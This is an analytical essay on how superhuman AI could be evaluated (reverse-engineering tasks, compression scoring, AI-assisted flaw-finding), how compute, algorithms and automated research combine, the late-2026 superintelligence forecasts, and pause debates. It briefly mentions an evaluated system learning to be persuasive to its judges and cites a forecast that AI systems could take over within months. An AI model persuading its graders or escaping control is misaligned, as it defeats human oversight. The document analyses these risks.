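One way to test superhuman ability is to start from the answer. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them, so the tester doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. MirrorCode, which Import AI (2026) describes, does something similar with software. An AI system has to write a program that does the same thing as an existing one, which it can use but whose source code it can't see. METR and Epoch AI think one of the tasks would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 completed it in 14 hours, for $251.

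Developers could generate a huge number of such tests automatically. But they can't create one by working backwards from a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because no cure is known.

Contests can also grade systems that are better than any human. Two systems can play a game, or one can attack a computer network that the other defends, and the rules determine who wins. But the result only shows how a system compares with its rivals, and a system could beat them all because they share a weakness. Somebody also still has to judge a contest between two essays or two economic policies.

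Compression tests can grade a system without a judge. The system predicts a file piece by piece, and each piece adds −log₂(p) bits to its score, where p is the probability the system gave to the piece that came next. A piece it considered 50% likely adds one bit, and a piece it considered 25% likely adds two. The total is the length of the compressed file, so a system that finds more patterns gets a lower, better score, even if no person knows those patterns. Testers can use data recorded after training, which the system can't have memorised.

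But the savings don't measure how important a pattern is. General relativity would hardly shorten a table of Mercury's positions, because its correction to Newton's prediction is small. A shorter proof can also be harder to read. Sernau's readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

People can also use AI to help them judge. Checking an error that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a 940-page draft like Masullo's. Testers can measure how well this works by planting known flaws and counting how many the assisted judges catch. AI help works best when the flaw is in one particular place. It is less reliable if the assistant has the same blind spots as the system it examines, or if that system has learned to be persuasive.

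The remaining option is to wait for real outcomes, and sometimes the wait is short. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned to an older or a newer Claude model had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a result that can be scored by timing the script. But by the time a five-year research programme produced results, the model that proposed it would be almost 17 doublings behind on METR's trend.

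### Whether poor grading stops progress

These problems do not stop progress in fields with reliable checks, which include much of mathematics and programming. They make progress slower and more expensive in other fields, so labs have a strong incentive to train on what they can check.

The need for human judgment could also limit how much AI speeds up research. According to Fortune, OpenAI's staff still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By Amdahl's law, if judging takes up a tenth of research time and people keep doing it at the same speed, research can go at most ten times as fast.

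Todd thinks that more efficient learning algorithms could speed up progress on hard-to-check tasks, and that finding them is probably a checkable task. An algorithm that learned well from a few slow or unreliable judgements would remove much of the problem. But a lab could recognise such an algorithm only by measuring general ability, which is the hardest kind of grading. A lab that compares training methods only by their results in mathematics and programming will tend to pick the ones that help most in those subjects, and could miss a method that would improve judgement everywhere else.

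## How the routes combine, and what forecasters expect

A more efficient learning algorithm would need fewer judgements from a grader, and it might also let more copies of the AI run on the same chips. The routes to ASI affect one another in many such ways, so progress on any one route is a poor guide to when ASI might arrive. Forecasters also have to decide how far progress on one route can make up for a shortage on another.

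### Complements and substitutes

Two things are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, like rice and pasta. They are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, like cars and petrol.

Compute and algorithms are both substitutes and complements. For a job that AI can already do, a threefold gain in efficiency is as good as three times as many chips. At the frontier, they are complements because some algorithms show their full advantage only at large scale.

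A lab can also use compute to generate synthetic data and run simulations, which can supply some of the extra data that a larger training run needs. But the lab still needs verifiers to pick out the good data, and real measurements to correct the simulator's errors.

Copies of an AI can work as researchers, but they run on the same chips that experiments need. Suppose research output is √(L · C), where L is the share of chips that runs the AI researchers and C is the share that runs experiments. An even split gives an output of 0.5. Using 90% of the chips for researchers gives only 0.3, which is 40% less.

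The other routes can replace real-world feedback only where people already know the rules or have recorded enough data. The table removes one route at a time and keeps the rest.

| Route removed | What remains possible | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Cheaper and better AI on today's chips | Experiments on large models |
| Many copies | A faster and more capable single system | Work that needs many approaches at once |
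| Better algorithms | Larger models and more copies of them | Abilities that present models lack, such as learning after training |
| AI that does AI research | Every other route, at the pace of human researchers | Hiring and training those researchers |
| Synthetic data | Learning from human text and real outcomes | The supply of good training data |
| Simulation | Mathematics, writing and practice on real equipment | Gathering experience, especially with robots |
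| Real-world feedback | Mathematics, much of programming and other work with known rules | New facts about the world |

Progress would mostly be slower without AI researchers or simulation. But without real-world feedback, an AI system could become superhuman in mathematics and still not be an ASI, because many of the tasks in the definition depend on facts that nobody has recorded.

### A model of AI and the economy

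Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines compute, algorithms and large numbers of AI workers in one economic model. Its inputs include the returns to research on chips and software, and the amount of compute that would automate every task. The model then repeats three steps:

1. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute.
2. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" to do them.
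3. The economy grows, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

GATE projects investment, automation and growth over time. Even under conservative assumptions, the model has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year while this happens. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings.

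The technical paper *GATE* (2025) identifies the "FLOP gap" as the main influence on the speed of automation. This is roughly the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating some tasks to automating all of them. Nobody has measured the gap, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold gap takes three years to close and a billionfold gap takes nine.

Growth also depends on how easily automated tasks can substitute for those that people still do. GATE's default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, which makes tasks complements. At that elasticity, if AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and the displaced workers moved to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour would rise about 2.5-fold. At 50% automation, it would rise nearly sixfold. This is why Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20% a year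 with only 30% of tasks automated.

Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. Its default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas actual capital spending is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. They also predict 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

GATE is even less suited to predicting when ASI will arrive. It leaves out data and assumes that enough compute can automate any task. In the model, software can improve explosively only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates. The GATE paper also cites an estimate that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The low end is about what the Colossus 2 data centre could do in nine months.

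### A model of the research loop

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, models AI research in much more detail. Its inputs include the leading lab's compute, the size of its research staff and measures of how well AI writes code. From these it simulates progress through several milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a lab's entire programming staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's "taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments.
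- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An ASI is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The last two milestones compare AI with individuals rather than organisations. Tens of thousands of fast copies of an AI that dominates top experts might still outperform an organisation.

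In the model, automated coding helps a lab run experiments faster until it runs short of compute. After that, gains come mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

This assumption matters most for the time from automated research to ASI. In the December 2025 version, better taste alone was enough for acceleration in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so if the first took a year, ten would take 26 years. In the project's previous model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten would take just over three years. The full model gives faster results than taste alone would because the lab also gets more chips.

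The forecast date for the automated coder depended most on how METR's time horizons would grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this dependence. Changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, put uplift at 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. An automated coder would need an uplift of about 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months, until spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. The later stages are also slower in the updated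 forecast, because a lab has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms.

Three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic overturned the forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's report that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

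Updating the model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later. The weakness of this method is that when a model gives an event a 4% chance, the simulations that match it have unusual settings, and the model may be wrong in ways that no setting can fix.

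Eli Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2032.

### Individual forecasts in late 2026

If the speedup from AI compounds as Cotra thinks it could, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends heavily on how fast the speedup compounds. If progress stays at twice its old pace, next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every six months from there, next year will bring about four years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, almost eleven.

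Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads "naively" as an acknowledgement that the extrapolation is oversimplified. Cotra's own point about ideas running out is an important caveat, because it means AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. The extrapolation also starts from a single year at one company.

Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In the new forecast, Patel assumes that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year.

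Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

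In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between them. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Genewein and colleagues decline to give a date. They argue that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties grow so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. Progress could continue well beyond AGI, or the current approach could reach its limits by the end of this decade. They do say, in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, that ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

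DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and thinks it may take one or two more big breakthroughs. His colleague Shane Legg, one of the report's authors, has held since 2001 that human-level AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Surveys of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts and successful forecasters about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's latest published wave, which covers when AGI might arrive and what might enable or block it.

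The panel has already underestimated AI at least once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents did it within a year. The forecast implies about a 6% chance of this in the first year, assuming the event was equally likely in each year until it happened. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's other forecasts were too slow, although one surprise does not discredit it. In most of those forecasts, the experts expected far less progress than the leaders of AI labs were predicting.

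In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts directly about the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. They ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2040 and a 90% chance that it would exist by 2075.

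They then asked how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Patel and Kokotajlo expect much shorter intervals, but they start from AI that is already excellent at AI research. A system that could work in most professions in 2012 might have been a poor AI researcher.

The groups also disagreed, with participants at a conference on AGI giving a 90% chance within thirty years and the most-cited AI researchers giving 50%. The conference participants were also much more likely to reply, and made up over 40% of the respondents. Only 40% of all respondents named artificial neural networks, the basis of today's models, among the approaches that would contribute most. So even respondents whose dates turn out to be right may have based them on mistaken expectations about which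 approaches would matter.

### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether better thinking can substitute for more chips and data. Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed supply of compute and real-world data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months, but thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. ASI could come much sooner if compute and thinking are good substitutes, but if they are complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, progress remains tied to the growth of the chip supply and a date like 2040 for ASI is reasonable.

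The short forecasts also assume that success at AI research will soon spread to everything else. Kokotajlo expects AI's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. This is plausible for weaknesses that better algorithms can fix, but less plausible for work that depends on slow experiments or on results that people cannot easily grade.

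Forecasters also weigh METR's findings differently, and those findings leave a wide range of possible speedups. A forecasting model that compounds from a 1.7x speedup will give a very different date from one that starts at 1.2x.

Finally, forecasters disagree partly about which milestone to forecast. An AI that surpasses every individual expert might arrive well before one that outperforms a large organisation of experts. Neither would transform the economy at once. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

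### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to slow down all the routes at once. The AI Futures forecasts assume this won't happen, so if it might, they overstate the chance of ASI by any given date. For example, if a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

Calls to slow down became much more urgent in late 2026. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better,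 and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should centre on an intelligence explosion.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

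Keeping a model inside the lab would affect some routes more than others. The lab would lose revenue and user feedback, but the model could still write code, run experiments and generate training data. Recursive improvement could therefore continue while outsiders saw only older models. Anthropic points out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A limit on compute would have a wider effect, because training, running copies of a model, synthetic data, simulation and research experiments all use it. But better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years a training run could achieve what now takes nine times as much compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to offset this, although algorithms would probably improve more slowly with less compute for experiments.

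Competition makes it hard for any lab to stop alone. If its rivals are progressing at twice the old pace, a lab that pauses for six months falls behind by what used to be a year of progress. It also loses sales while still paying for its data centres. The American and Chinese governments face a similar problem, since neither wants the other to get ahead. But racing doesn't guarantee a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed.

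The length of a pause may also differ from the delay it causes. If a pause stopped large training runs but factories kept making chips, labs would restart with far more compute. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that progress from AGI to ASI could be extremely fast if AGI came late, because so much compute would have built up by then. A two-year pause might therefore delay ASI by less than two years, unless researchers used the time to find problems that took longer to solve.
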